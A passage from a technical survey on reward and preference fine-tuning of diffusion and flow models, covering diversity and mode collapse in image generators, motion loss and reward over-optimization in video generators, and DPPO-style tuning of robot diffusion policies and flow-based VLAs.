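where τ is training time and r_avg is the average reward over all outputs. Modes with above-average rewards grow at the expense of the others. The solution is proportional to w_k(0) exp(r_k τ), which is the KL-penalized optimum with β = 1/τ. Training without a penalty thus passes through the same distributions as a penalty that steadily weakens. In the example above, the 95% share for C appears at τ = 4. Tied modes keep their relative shares throughout.

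This equation assumes that training always covers every mode, but policy gradient methods learn only from images that the current model generates. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that once the model stops producing some kind of image, that kind contributes nothing to the gradient. The KL penalty can't bring it back either, because the penalty is also an average over the model's own samples. In groups of 24 images, a mode with a probability of 1% is missing from 79% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% from 98%. A mode could therefore disappear by chance even if its reward equals the highest and the exact optimum would keep it.

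In language models, developers often counter this with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the model's choices are. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, show why the bonus doesn't work for flow models. Each random denoising step is Gaussian, with entropy

H = (d/2) log(2πe σ_t² h),

where d is the number of values in the image. The noise schedule fixes every term. Training moves only the mean, so the bonus is constant and its gradient is zero. In their experiments, the entropy stayed constant while the images became visibly more alike. The paths remain random, but more and more of them lead to similar pictures.

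### Limits of the KL penalty

The KL penalty depends on the weights, but the penalty for lost variety is surprisingly small. If a model drops outputs that make up half of the reference model's probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, the KL divergence is only log 2, or 0.69. If the outputs it keeps make up just 1%, the divergence is 4.6. With a small β, a modest gain in reward can outweigh either penalty.

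*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which language models lost much of their variety despite a KL penalty.

The KL penalty is also weakest early in generation, when most of an image's diversity is determined. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues generated images that shared their first few denoising steps and then diverged. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the overall change in diversity. But each step's KL penalty divides the squared change in the mean by σ_t². Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, σ_t² is 81 times as large at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1, so a change near the start of generation receives 1/81 of the penalty that the same change receives near the end.

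### Comparing methods at equal reward

Any method can preserve diversity by changing the model less, so a fair test compares methods at the same reward. Researchers run each method at many settings and plot reward against diversity. The better method keeps more diversity at each level of reward.

Measuring the trade-off between reward and diversity under a KL penalty takes a separate training run for each penalty weight. When Jena and colleagues added the penalty to DRaFT, each run took 32 GPU hours. The suitable weight also varied widely between models. SDXL gave good images at a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1.

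LoRA scaling multiplies the trained LoRA weights by a factor below 1 during generation, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. Varying the factor gives a range of models from one training run. Clark and colleagues found that LoRA scaling limited overfitting to the reward better than a KL penalty or early stopping did. In Jena and colleagues' tests, it tended to beat the KL penalty for models trained on PickScore, but the KL penalty tended to do better for models trained on HPSv2. The KL penalty was weak in both studies because its gradient came only from the last denoising step, when the layout is already settled.

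### Protecting the early steps

If early steps determine most of the variety, tuning can leave them unchanged. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this premise on a model that generates faces without prompts. They ran a DDPO-tuned model for part of the process and then switched to the original. Most of the difference in the final image came from the early steps.

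Hierarchical reward fine-tuning adds noise to a clean image up to an intermediate step, generates several new images from that point, and applies DDPO only to the steps that follow. One version starts from fixed windows of steps, such as 8 to 12, 18 to 22 and 28 to 32 out of 40. The other chooses the starting step during training, weighing the gain in reward against the distance from the original image.

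| Training goal | Measure | Original | DDPO | Fixed windows | Chosen steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High aesthetic score | Aesthetic score | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
| High aesthetic score | Vendi Score | 10.3 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Large files | File size | 17.3 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 38.8 |
| Large files | Vendi Score | 10.3 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| Small files | File size | 17.3 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
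| Small files | Vendi Score | 10.3 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 12.8 |

When trained to produce large files, both versions beat DDPO on reward and variety. On the aesthetic task, fixed windows kept nearly all the variety but achieved only 16% of DDPO's gain in reward, while chosen steps achieved 68%. Barceló and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal aesthetic scores, so part of the extra variety may come from weaker tuning. Training for small files raised the Vendi Score above the original model's under every method. The researchers don't count this as an improvement because they aimed to preserve the original range of images, and images outside that range can raise the score.

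Annealed importance guidance, from Jena and colleagues, protects the early steps during generation and needs no further training. It blends the noise estimates of the reference and tuned models:

ε = γ(t) ε_ref + (1 − γ(t)) ε_θ.

The reference model's weight, γ(t), falls from 1 at the start of generation to 0 at the end, so the reference model determines the composition and the tuned model completes the image. This resembles the blending method of Jin and colleagues, except that the mixture changes during generation.

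Jena and colleagues tested annealed importance guidance (AIG), a regularization method applied at inference, on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL fine-tuned with DRaFT. For models trained on PickScore, AIG gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than KL penalties or LoRA scaling. With HPSv2 the advantage was smaller. In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes on sets of nine images. They preferred AIG to plain DRaFT for variety and quality, and its images fit the prompts about as well.

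The method assumes that every composition from the reference model has a high-reward version nearby. Jena and colleagues expect this to hold for style but not necessarily for the number or position of objects. The same concern applies to any method that protects the early denoising steps, because those steps determine the layout. Flow-GRPO made its largest gains on counting and position, which depend on layout.

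### Rewarding variety

The other main approach makes diversity part of the reward. Tan and colleagues, for example, replace the useless entropy bonus with one based on image features. They decode the noisy images, pass them through an encoder such as PickScore's, and measure how spread out the resulting features are. Liu, He and Li describe a narrower method, DisCo, for images of several people, which compares all the faces in an image and penalizes those that look too similar.

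DiverseGRPO clusters the images for each prompt by their DreamSim distances. If a prompt has N images, each image in a cluster of n_k gets a bonus of √(N/n_k). For example, if 16 portraits form a cluster of 12 facing the camera and a cluster of 4 in profile, each portrait facing the camera gets a bonus of 1.15 and each profile gets 2. Training adds 0.7 times the bonus to the quality score. DiverseGRPO also changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For the first four denoising steps, the penalty is half the squared difference between the two models' means, without dividing by σ_t², and after that there is no penalty.

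At similar quality, DiverseGRPO achieved higher DreamSim diversity than Flow-GRPO, by 19% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 14% on FLUX.1-dev with PickScore as the reward, and by 14% on Stable Diffusion with HPSv3. DiverseGRPO also uses DreamSim to define its clusters, which favors it on this measure, but its FID against the original model's images improved too. Liu and colleagues left out Flow-GRPO's KL penalty because it slowed training too much for a direct comparison, so the result doesn't show that DiverseGRPO beats a well-tuned penalty.

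DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, has three parts. For each prompt, it generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half that lie closest together. This narrows the range of rewards, so outliers have less influence. It also adds random noise to the prompt's embedding, mostly in the early steps. Finally, it gives each image a bonus for differing from the rest of its group, with a cap to discourage strange, low-quality images.

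The bonus can change which policy is best, although Liu and colleagues offer a proof that it does not. They write the bonus as a sum of changes in diversity from step to step, a standard device in reinforcement learning. That device normally requires the sum to be the same for every outcome, but here the sum equals the diversity score of the finished image. With a bonus weight of 1, an image with a reward of 0.9 and a diversity score of 0.2 would therefore beat one with a reward of 1.0 and a diversity score of 0.05. The bonus would need to change the optimum to prevent collapse, because an unchanged optimum would still collapse as β approaches zero.

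The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward. The three diversity columns compare the tuned models at matched reward, and the last column compares them at matched diversity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | DreamSim diversity | Recall | Vendi Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.647 | 1.000 | 72.7 | 0.173 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.069 | 36.2 | 0.735 |
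| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.083 | 39.1 | 0.741 |
| GARDO | 0.444 | 0.139 | 43.1 | 0.854 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 0.127 | 42.6 | 0.859 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.172 | 44.0 | 0.913 |

Across two models, two rewards and four diversity measures, DRIFT's average advantage over the other tuning methods at matched reward ranged from 3.88% to 81.42%. The largest advantage was in recall in this table, where DRIFT scored 0.172 and the others scored between 0.069 and 0.139, though all of them had lost most of the original model's range. The smallest was in the Vendi Score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2, where DiverseGRPO did better than DRIFT (48.7 against 45.9). Measured by DreamSim, DRIFT avoided about a third of the diversity loss that GRPO caused on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and about half on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same reward.

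The KL penalty prevented only 9% of the loss of diversity on Stable Diffusion 3.5, much less than the Flow-GRPO samples suggest. But the effect depends heavily on β, so one can't tell from a single setting how well a carefully tuned penalty would do.

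## Video generators and the loss of motion

Preference tuning can make a generator's videos look better but contain less motion. Methods developed for images need few changes to their formulas to work on video, but many automated scorers judge motion poorly, and human raters often choose the clip with less motion.

### What video adds

A five-second clip of 81 frames at 832 by 480 pixels contains about 97 million numbers, 123 times as many as a 512 by 512 image. Video models therefore compress clips in time as well as in space. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Video Generation Models* that this compression makes motion harder to control precisely during tuning. Small errors in single frames also build up over a clip, and goals such as stability and lively movement conflict with each other. Reliable labels for movement are scarce and expensive.

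Generating clips for training takes a lot of computation too. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tuned one model with several methods on the same hardware. Flow-GRPO took 19 times as long per epoch as ordinary fine-tuning, largely because it recomputes probabilities for all 25 denoising steps.

### Separate scores for looks, motion and text

A single score can hide a loss of movement when sharpness improves. Liu and colleagues therefore collected separate judgments of visual quality, motion quality and text alignment to build VideoReward, which many papers call VideoAlign. They used twelve generators to produce 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts. Professional annotators then compared 182,000 pairs of videos, choosing a winner or declaring a tie on each criterion.

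The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, and a scorer trained with it often gave tied videos clearly different rewards. Liu and colleagues used a version with a third outcome, in which

P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ exp(r_B)).

With θ = 5, two videos with equal rewards have a 67% chance of tying. If video A's reward is two points higher, it wins about 60% of the time and ties 38%.

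VideoReward is a small vision-language model that processes the video before the prompt. It computes visual and motion quality scores at two markers between the video and the prompt, so the prompt can't influence them. It computes the text alignment score at a third marker, after the prompt. Earlier scorers computed every score at the end, so the same video could get a different visual score with a different prompt.

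VideoReward matched human judgments of motion quality on 75% of video pairs from recent generators, excluding ties. VideoScore, an older scorer, matched them on 51%, barely better than chance. *SkyReels-V2* (2025) also attributes scorers' poor judgment of motion to outdated training videos. It collects new motion labels semi-automatically and uses DPO to improve motion quality alone.

Improving one of the three scores can lower another. Liu and colleagues showed this with reward guidance, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adds the reward's gradient to the velocity at each sampling step. Videos guided towards visual and motion quality beat the original model's on motion in 93% of comparisons, but on text alignment in only 27%. Videos guided towards text alignment alone won 70% of comparisons on text alignment and 46% on motion. VideoReward itself judged these comparisons,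 and Liu and colleagues warn that a generator can learn to exploit it during training.

### Preference pairs without human labels

*VideoDPO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adapted Diffusion-DPO to video and replaced the human rater with a composite score. The model generates four videos for each of 10,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring video becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

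The composite, OmniScore, covers the look of single frames, the match with the prompt and five properties of the change between frames: a stable subject, a stable background, little flicker, smooth movement and the amount of movement. A frozen clip would score perfectly on the first four of these properties, so the composite depends on the amount of movement to penalize stillness.

VideoDPO also gives more weight to pairs with unusual scores, since these tend to differ more clearly. If p_w and p_l are the frequencies of the two scores among all generated videos, the weight is proportional to

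(p_w p_l)^(−0.36).

A pair whose scores are both ten times as rare as another pair's gets 5.2 times the weight.

Preference tuning raised the total score of VideoCrafter2, an open video model, from 80.4 to 81.9 on the VBench benchmark, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 78.8. Two other models gained less than a point. The method's OmniScore follows VBench's own categories, so the test favors it. VideoCrafter2's PickScore didn't change.

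### Motion collapse

In motion collapse, generated videos show less movement while the training reward rises. Researchers usually measure movement with VBench's Dynamic Degree, the percentage of videos in which optical flow (the estimated displacement of pixels between frames) is large enough to count as motion.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraftOOD*, measured the effect on Wan2.1-1.3B, an open video model. They trained it to maximize the HPSv3 reward with three methods: FlowAWR, DiffusionNFT and Flash-GRPO, a policy gradient method that saves computation by updating on a single denoising step. For the last two rows of the table, they added videos from other generators to the training. They measured motion quality with VideoReward, which they did not use as a reward in these runs.

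| Method | Dynamic Degree | HPSv3 | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.61 | 4.70 | −0.34 |
| Flash-GRPO | 28.67 | 5.11 | −0.43 |
| DiffusionNFT | 14.24 | 7.23 | 0.21 |
| FlowAWR | 4.86 | 8.10 | 0.47 |
| DiffusionNFT with external videos | 41.12 | 6.55 | −0.25 |
| GraftOOD | 44.41 | 7.32 | −0.07 |

Methods that raised HPSv3 more produced videos with less motion. FlowAWR removed nine-tenths of the measured motion, yet its videos got the best motion-quality score in the table.

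HPSv3 rates still images, and the training reward was its average score over the best 30% of a clip's frames. This average ignores the order of the frames. Repeating a clip's best frame 81 times would score at least as high as the original clip, so the reward does not encourage motion.

Scoring the whole video didn't solve the problem. When Fu and colleagues trained directly on VideoReward's motion-quality score, the score rose but Dynamic Degree fell. Adding an optical-flow reward to HPSv3 slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

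Their own method, GraftOOD, supplies examples of motion instead of another score. They collected 9,588 videos for 2,397 prompts from stronger generators, such as Kling and Seedance. In about one-sixth of the prompt groups, four of the eight videos come from this collection, so roughly one training video in twelve is external. The model learns its own videos with FlowAWR's reward-based targets and the external ones with the ordinary flow-matching target. At each noisy video x_t, the best velocity is

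v = (1 − w) v_reward + w v_external,

where w is the probability that x_t came from an external video.

GraftOOD recovered most of the motion and kept about three-quarters of FlowAWR's gain in HPSv3. Using more external video increased motion but lowered HPSv3. With external videos in half the groups, Dynamic Degree rose to 48.68 and HPSv3 fell to 6.68. With external videos in one-sixth of the groups, and two per group instead of four, Dynamic Degree was 31.41 and HPSv3 was 7.60. Fu and colleagues didn't compare these models with one fine-tuned on the external videos alone, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement imitation alone would give.

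A higher Dynamic Degree does not always mean better motion, because the optical flow it measures is also large when a body warps or a texture flickers. Flash-GRPO with external videos scored 58.26, well above the original model, but one of its sample clips shows a basketball player whose body deforms. Fu and colleagues suggest that such deformation may have inflated the score.

### Scorers that reward stillness

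Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, tested whether scorers detect missing motion. They made three altered copies of each edited video. One copy changes the picture only every two frames, another only every four, and the third repeats the first frame throughout. Everything else about the edit stays the same.

VideoReward's motion-quality score ranked one of the altered copies highest in 98% of cases. It averaged −0.65 for the originals and −0.13 for the frozen clips. A composite of prompt match, similarity to the source video and consistency over time ranked an altered copy highest in 97% of cases. Consistency measures are especially easy to satisfy by freezing a clip, because identical frames are perfectly consistent.

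In a study with 25 raters, 96% of votes favored the original video over the copy with two-frame holds, and 98% favored it over the copy with four-frame holds. Across these pairs and others with motion copied from a different video, VideoReward's motion score matched the majority of raters only 23% of the time.

Part of the problem is the scorer's limited ability to detect alterations. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal features of another reward model, which they later improved. The classifier distinguished originals from frozen clips with 96% accuracy, but reached only 53% for the two mild alterations, about the same as guessing. Liu and colleagues also designed VideoReward to sample only two frames per second, which can hide a brief hold, but the low frame rate can't explain its high scores for completely frozen clips.

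Li and colleagues' solution was to give the scorer the differences between successive frames as a separate input. They trained it to rank original edits above held and frozen copies. They also included copies with random jitter as negative examples, so that the scorer wouldn't simply reward more movement. Another loss term kept its scores close to the old model's quality scores.

The new scorer never ranked an altered copy highest. This is partly because it had trained on the same kinds of alteration, but it also detected some kinds of freezing that were not in its training data. It matched the majority of human raters on 87% of pairs. Li and colleagues then tuned two video models with DRaFT-1, which backpropagates a reward through the last denoising step. The table shows how much the amount of motion changed.

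| Training reward | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Optical-flow reward | −35% | −88% |
| Motion-aware scorer | +1% | +9% |

The composite's bias towards stillness did not always remove motion, though the CogVideoX-2b result comes from only eight source videos. Choosing the highest-scoring of several ordinary outputs barely affected motion. The model lost motion when training pushed it beyond the clips it would normally produce, as in other cases of reward over-optimization.

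### Raters who choose slow clips

Even a perfect scorer of human preferences could discourage motion if those preferences favor slow clips. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) reports that current generators make clean slow videos, but their fast ones often contain flicker or distorted limbs. Raters who compare the two tend to choose the clean one. DPO then trains the generator to make slower videos, even though the raters didn't ask for less movement.

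Raters dislike artifacts, which are more common in fast videos, but they don't favor stillness itself. This fits with the votes for moving clips in Li and colleagues' study, where the original and the altered copy had the same visual flaws, and holding frames makes a video stutter. A scorer trained on raters' choices may still learn to favor stillness.

To remove the shortcut, Wu and colleagues build pairs that move alike. They take a real video x and mix it with two different noise samples:

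x_t = (1 − t) x + t ε, with t between 0.65 and 0.8.

The model then denoises both mixtures. Early denoising steps determine the overall motion, and these two generations skip them, so both videos keep the movement of the real one. They differ in details such as the shape of a hand, which raters can judge without also choosing between fast and slow movement.

Pairs this similar teach the model less about visual quality and text. DenseDPO compensates with a label for each second of video. Over 60% of the pairs turned out to have some seconds in which one video was better and some in which the other was. Write R_f(x) for the implicit reward of second f, which is the reduction in denoising error relative to the reference model. The loss for videos x_a and x_b is

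L = −E log σ( β Σ l_f [R_f(x_a) − R_f(x_b)] ),

where l_f is 1 if raters preferred x_a in that second and −1 if they preferred x_b. Tied seconds drop out. This only works because the pairs are aligned, so the same second shows the same action in both videos.

The table shows results on 419 prompts about people in motion. The last two columns are VisionReward scores, from a learned video scorer.

| Method | Dynamic Degree | Visual quality | Text alignment |
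|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.69 | 0.112 | 0.261 |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.55 | 0.172 | 0.355 |
| Aligned pairs, one label each | 79.95 | 0.152 | 0.347 |
| DenseDPO | 84.73 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

Aligned pairs preserved about two-thirds of the motion that ordinary DPO lost, and segment labels preserved the rest while also improving visual quality. When Wu and colleagues collapsed the segment labels into one majority vote per video, the advantage disappeared, so the finer labels had produced it rather than more careful raters. DenseDPO needed only 10,000 labeled pairs, compared with 30,000 for ordinary DPO, but total annotation time was similar.

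Short segments also make automatic labels more useful. GPT o3, a general vision-language model, agreed with people on only 53% of five-second videos. Having it judge each second separately and taking the majority vote raised agreement to 71%. DenseDPO trained on GPT o3's segment labels came close to the results with human labels, although it used 5.5 times as many videos.

In *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid raters by using real videos as the preferred video in each pair. They selected 21,000 clips that clearly show physical effects. The model generates three videos from each clip's caption, and the one most like the real clip becomes a rejected example. Other rejected examples target narrower faults, and some of these are made by replacing the opening and closing frames of the real clip.

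### Rewards for motion itself

Video generators can also lose motion when they are trained without preference labels or a learned scorer. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, which animates a still image, on ordinary real videos, and the share of clips with noticeable motion dropped from 67% to 33%. *DynaForcing* (2026) describes a similar risk in distillation, which trains a fast generator to imitate a slower one. Static clips can satisfy an objective that measures only realism, so the method gives more weight to videos with more movement.

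SHIFT, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, uses two rewards based on the movement of pixels. The first looks at neighboring frames. If I is the brightness at a point and u the estimated optical flow, then

δ = ∂I/∂t + u · ∇I,

where t here is time in the video. When a pattern moves without changing brightness, δ is zero. For example, if brightness increases by 10 levels per pixel to the right and the pattern moves right by two pixels per frame, brightness at a fixed point falls by 20 levels per frame. The two terms cancel.

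Pushing δ towards zero would be a bad objective, since δ is also zero in a frozen video. Ye and colleagues got blurry, static results when they tried it. They train a classifier to tell the δ maps of real videos from those of generated ones, and use its output as one reward. The other reward comes from a similar classifier that is given the paths of randomly chosen points over the whole clip.

The generator trains on its own videos, weighted by their advantages, and on real videos with the ordinary denoising loss. The classifiers keep training on the generator's newest output. The table shows results for Stable Video Diffusion. VBench's motion category covers flicker, smoothness and Dynamic Degree, while the motion score measures the amount of motion.

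| Method | VBench appearance | VBench motion | Motion score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.68 | 85.89 | 4.39 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.07 | 76.09 | 2.69 | 1× |
| DenseDPO | 83.73 | 86.03 | 4.34 | 2.40× |
| Flow-GRPO | 83.61 | 86.67 | 4.44 | 19.35× |
| SHIFT | 83.69 | 86.70 | 4.40 | 2.46× |

SHIFT avoids the damage from fine-tuning but improves the original model only slightly. Its quality is about the same as Flow-GRPO's, and its main advantage is shorter training time. Results on the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 followed the same pattern, with a motion score of 2.96 before training, 1.94 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.93 after SHIFT.

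A motion reward can itself be over-optimized. In a run with only the neighboring-frame reward and a fixed classifier, VBench motion rose to 91.0, but appearance fell to 81.6, and Fréchet Video Distance, the video counterpart of FID, worsened from 396 to 503. Updating the classifiers, adding the long-range reward and training both loss terms at the same noise level lowered the distance to 402, but also lowered VBench motion to 87.0.

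### Rewards computed on latents

Turning compressed video, or latents, back into pixels for every reward takes a lot of computation. A latent reward model skips this step by scoring the noisy latents directly, often with some of the generator's own layers, and can give feedback in the middle of generation.

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains why training exploits such rewards so quickly. Latents are continuous, so tiny changes can raise the score, and they are scored without being decoded. The reward gradient reaches the generator through a single denoising step. Developers may also miss the problem because they don't look at the noisy latents.

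When Su and colleagues trained Wan2.1-1.3B against a fixed latent reward, the reward approached its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur at step 15, showed grid patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100. Adding the ordinary flow-matching loss slowed this deterioration. After 1,000 steps, the reward had risen from 0.64 to 0.74, while Dynamic Degree, a measure of motion, had fallen from 68 to 28. By step 500, the scorer rated generated latents above those from its training data (0.75 against 0.55).

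Their method, CoRe, retrains the scoring layers as the generator changes, with ten updates for each generator update. Let ℓ be the score, x_w and x_l the preferred and rejected videos from a dataset, and x_g a new video from the generator. The scorer minimizes

L = −E log σ(ℓ(x_w) − ℓ(x_g)) − 0.5 E log σ(ℓ(x_w) − ℓ(x_l)),

with all videos at the same noise level. The comparison with x_g keeps the scorer up to date. The comparison with x_l teaches it about quality, since otherwise it might learn only to recognize generated videos.

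The generator's reward loss pushes up the score of its video, x_g, only until it matches the score of x_w. Two other terms act as anchors. One is the flow-matching loss, and the other pulls the scorer's internal features for x_g towards those for x_w.

Retraining the scorer without these changes did not prevent the loss of motion. In two such runs, Dynamic Degree rose to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20, while the consistency and smoothness scores improved. With CoRe, Dynamic Degree was 87 after 600 steps. VBench's total score, measured separately, rose from 83.96 to 84.92. Training took about two hours on four GPUs.

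Imaging quality, however, fell from 67.9 to 64.4, almost as much as in the 1,000-step run with a fixed reward, and subjects became less consistent. Much of the extra motion came from the feature anchor, which makes the generator copy the camera and object movement of the dataset video. Some figures also differ between Su and colleagues' tables. The Dynamic Degree for the fixed reward at step 500 is 54 in one table and 67 in another. The collapse in the unanchored runs is much larger than these discrepancies, but the exact size of CoRe's advantage is uncertain.

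### Exploration without jitter

If a policy gradient method adds too much noise to a flow model's sampler, the video jitters, and its score reflects the jitter as well as the motion. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (Zheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the excess noise to the size of the sampling steps.

Flow-GRPO sets the noise for a whole step from its value at the start of the step, although the correct amount falls as t falls. For a step from t to s, it uses a variance of a² (t − s) t/(1 − t). Adding up the changing amount over the step gives

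a² [ log((1 − s)/(1 − t)) − (t − s) ].

In the step from t = 0.9 to s = 0.8, Flow-GRPO adds noise with a variance of 0.90a² instead of the correct 0.59a², so the standard deviation is 23% too large. The error is largest early in generation, when the model determines the overall motion.

Zheng and colleagues' method, SAGE-GRPO, uses the corrected noise and rescales the gradients so that the least noisy steps don't dominate training. It also applies two KL penalties. One limits each update, and the other keeps the model near a reference copy that they refresh at intervals, as GARDO does.

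On HunyuanVideo1.5, the method scored higher than Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO on all three VideoReward measures, CLIPScore and PickScore. These results don't show that the videos kept their motion, because VideoReward was also the training reward, its motion score tends to favor clips with less movement, and CLIPScore and PickScore were built for still images.

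## Tuning robot policies on task reward

Many robot tasks have a direct test of success, such as whether a peg is in its hole, whereas a scorer can misjudge the motion in a video. Researchers use the results of these tests to tune diffusion policies, often by extending the policy gradient methods first tried on images. The main difficulty is working out which of perhaps a thousand denoising steps helped, because a robot acts many times before anyone knows the result.

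### Policies that denoise actions

A diffusion policy generates robot commands the way an image model generates pixels. An observation o, such as camera images and joint positions, replaces the prompt, and the clean output x_0 is an action chunk. The robot executes some or all of the chunk, then the policy receives a new observation and the sampler starts again from fresh noise. Developers first train the policy on human demonstrations with the ordinary denoising loss.

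A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes a written instruction. π0 and π0.5 are two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence. In both, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and an attached network called the action head generates the chunk by flow matching. Some other VLAs output actions as tokens, so their likelihoods are as easy to compute as a language model's.

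Imitation is limited because demonstrators who control a robot remotely tend to move slowly, and because a small mistake can put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers. Tuning on task reward lets the policy practice in the situations it encounters.

### From task success to one denoising step

*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard et al., 2024) places DDPO's denoising process inside the robot's task. Its method, DPPO, has two levels of decisions. At the outer level, the policy receives an observation and chooses a chunk of actions. At the inner level, it builds that chunk through a series of denoising steps, as in DDPO. After the last step, the robot executes the chunk and the next series begins.

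An episode of 100 chunks with 10 denoising steps each contains 1,000 decisions, possibly with a single reward at the end. Earlier researchers had expected policy gradients to be too noisy for this. DPPO keeps the problem manageable by estimating values only at the outer level. A second network, the critic, predicts the future reward V(o_j) from the observation before chunk j. The advantage of a denoising step in that chunk is

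A_{j,k} = γ_d^k (R_j − V(o_j)),

where R_j is the discounted reward from chunk j onwards and k is the number of denoising steps left in the chunk. The factor γ_d, between 0 and 1, gives the noisier steps less weight.

Suppose a robot succeeds and receives a reward of 1 ten chunks after chunk j. With a discount of 0.99 per chunk, R_j is 0.904. If the critic had predicted 0.60, the result was 0.304 better than expected. With γ_d = 0.9, the last denoising step of chunk j gets an advantage of 0.304, and the step nine places earlier gets 0.118. Training then makes each of these steps more likely, within the same clipping limits as in DDPO. (In practice, DPPO blends observed rewards with the critic's later predictions to reduce noise.)

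Often only the last few denoising steps need tuning. Ren and colleagues copy the network, use the frozen original for the early steps and train the copy on the rest, for example the last 10 of 20. They treat the partly denoised chunk as part of the state the copy acts on, so the policy gradient for the remaining steps is still valid. This saved time and memory without lowering final performance, probably because a pretrained policy already makes roughly the right movement and fails through imprecision, which the late steps can correct. Switching to a different route can require tuning more steps. On a simulated obstacle course, DPPO learned faster than simpler policies only when it tuned enough denoising steps.

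The late denoising steps also need enough noise for exploration. The usual noise schedule ends with a standard deviation of about 0.0001, which is too small to change the robot's movement much, so DPPO raises the minimum to between 0.01 and 0.1.

### DPPO in simulation and on hardware

Ren and colleagues tested DPPO on Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with a reward of 1 for success. On Transport, the hardest task, which requires two arms, DPPO succeeded more than 90% of the time when it received exact object positions. With camera images as input, it succeeded more than half the time, while a policy that draws its actions from a single Gaussian stayed at 0%.

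They also tuned policies for simulated furniture assembly, starting from 50 demonstrations per task. Without any training on real data, the policy for attaching a table leg succeeded in 16 of 20 trials on a real robot. The Gaussian policy had reached 88% success in simulation, but on the real robot its movements were jittery and it failed every trial. Adding an imitation loss kept it closer to its starting point and raised its real success rate to 50%, but lowered its simulated rate to 53%.

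Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REFINE-DP*, later found a larger gap between simulated and real success on a humanoid. They used DPPO to tune a diffusion policy that plans hand and body movements, while a separate controller moves the joints. Tuning raised success in simulation from 50–70% to over 90%. In 20 real trials per task, the robot succeeded 14 times at picking up a box, 10 times at carrying one to another table and 15 times at opening a door and walking through. Gu and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in the estimated object positions and differences between simulated and real dynamics.

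### Flow-based VLAs

A flow-based action head needs added randomness before DPPO's approach can work. *π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways to add it. Flow-SDE uses Flow-GRPO's random sampler inside DPPO's two levels. For each chunk, it makes one randomly chosen denoising step random and the rest deterministic, which halves training time. Flow-Noise trains an extra network to set how much noise to add at each step and discards that network after tuning. Flow-Noise also treats the whole denoising path as one decision and adds up the log-likelihoods of its steps.

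The table shows success rates for π0 on four simulated benchmarks, before and after tuning.

| Method | LIBERO | ManiSkill | MetaWorld | CALVIN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.6% | 38.4% | 50.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| Flow-SDE | 96.1% | 78.8% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 78.7% |
| Flow-Noise | 97.6% | 77.8% | 85.8% | 59.9% | 80.3% |

Flow-SDE raised π0.5's average from 55.6% to 86.6%. On LIBERO, π0.5 started from only a few demonstrations and reached 98.3% with Flow-Noise, above the 96.9% from imitation on the full set.

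The amount of noise matters as much as it did for images. On one group of LIBERO tasks, π0 started with a 65.2% success rate. It reached 73.1% after 100 training steps with a noise level of 0.2, and 98.1% with 0.8. Longer action chunks helped the imitation policy but limited later learning. With 20 actions per chunk, success rose from 72.6% to 89.2%, whereas with 10 it rose from 70.5% to 95.5%. Chen and colleagues explain that a longer chunk makes it harder to tell which actions earned the reward.

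### Ratios from the flow-matching loss

Another group of methods avoids the denoising path altogether. If tuning lowers the flow-matching loss on an action, these methods assume that the action has become more likely. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFFT*, replace the likelihood ratio in the clipped objective with

ρ = exp( k [L_old(x_0) − L_θ(x_0)] ),

where L is the denoising or flow-matching loss on the executed action x_0 and k is a scale that they tune. They add fresh noise to the action and use the same noise for both losses, so that much of the randomness cancels.

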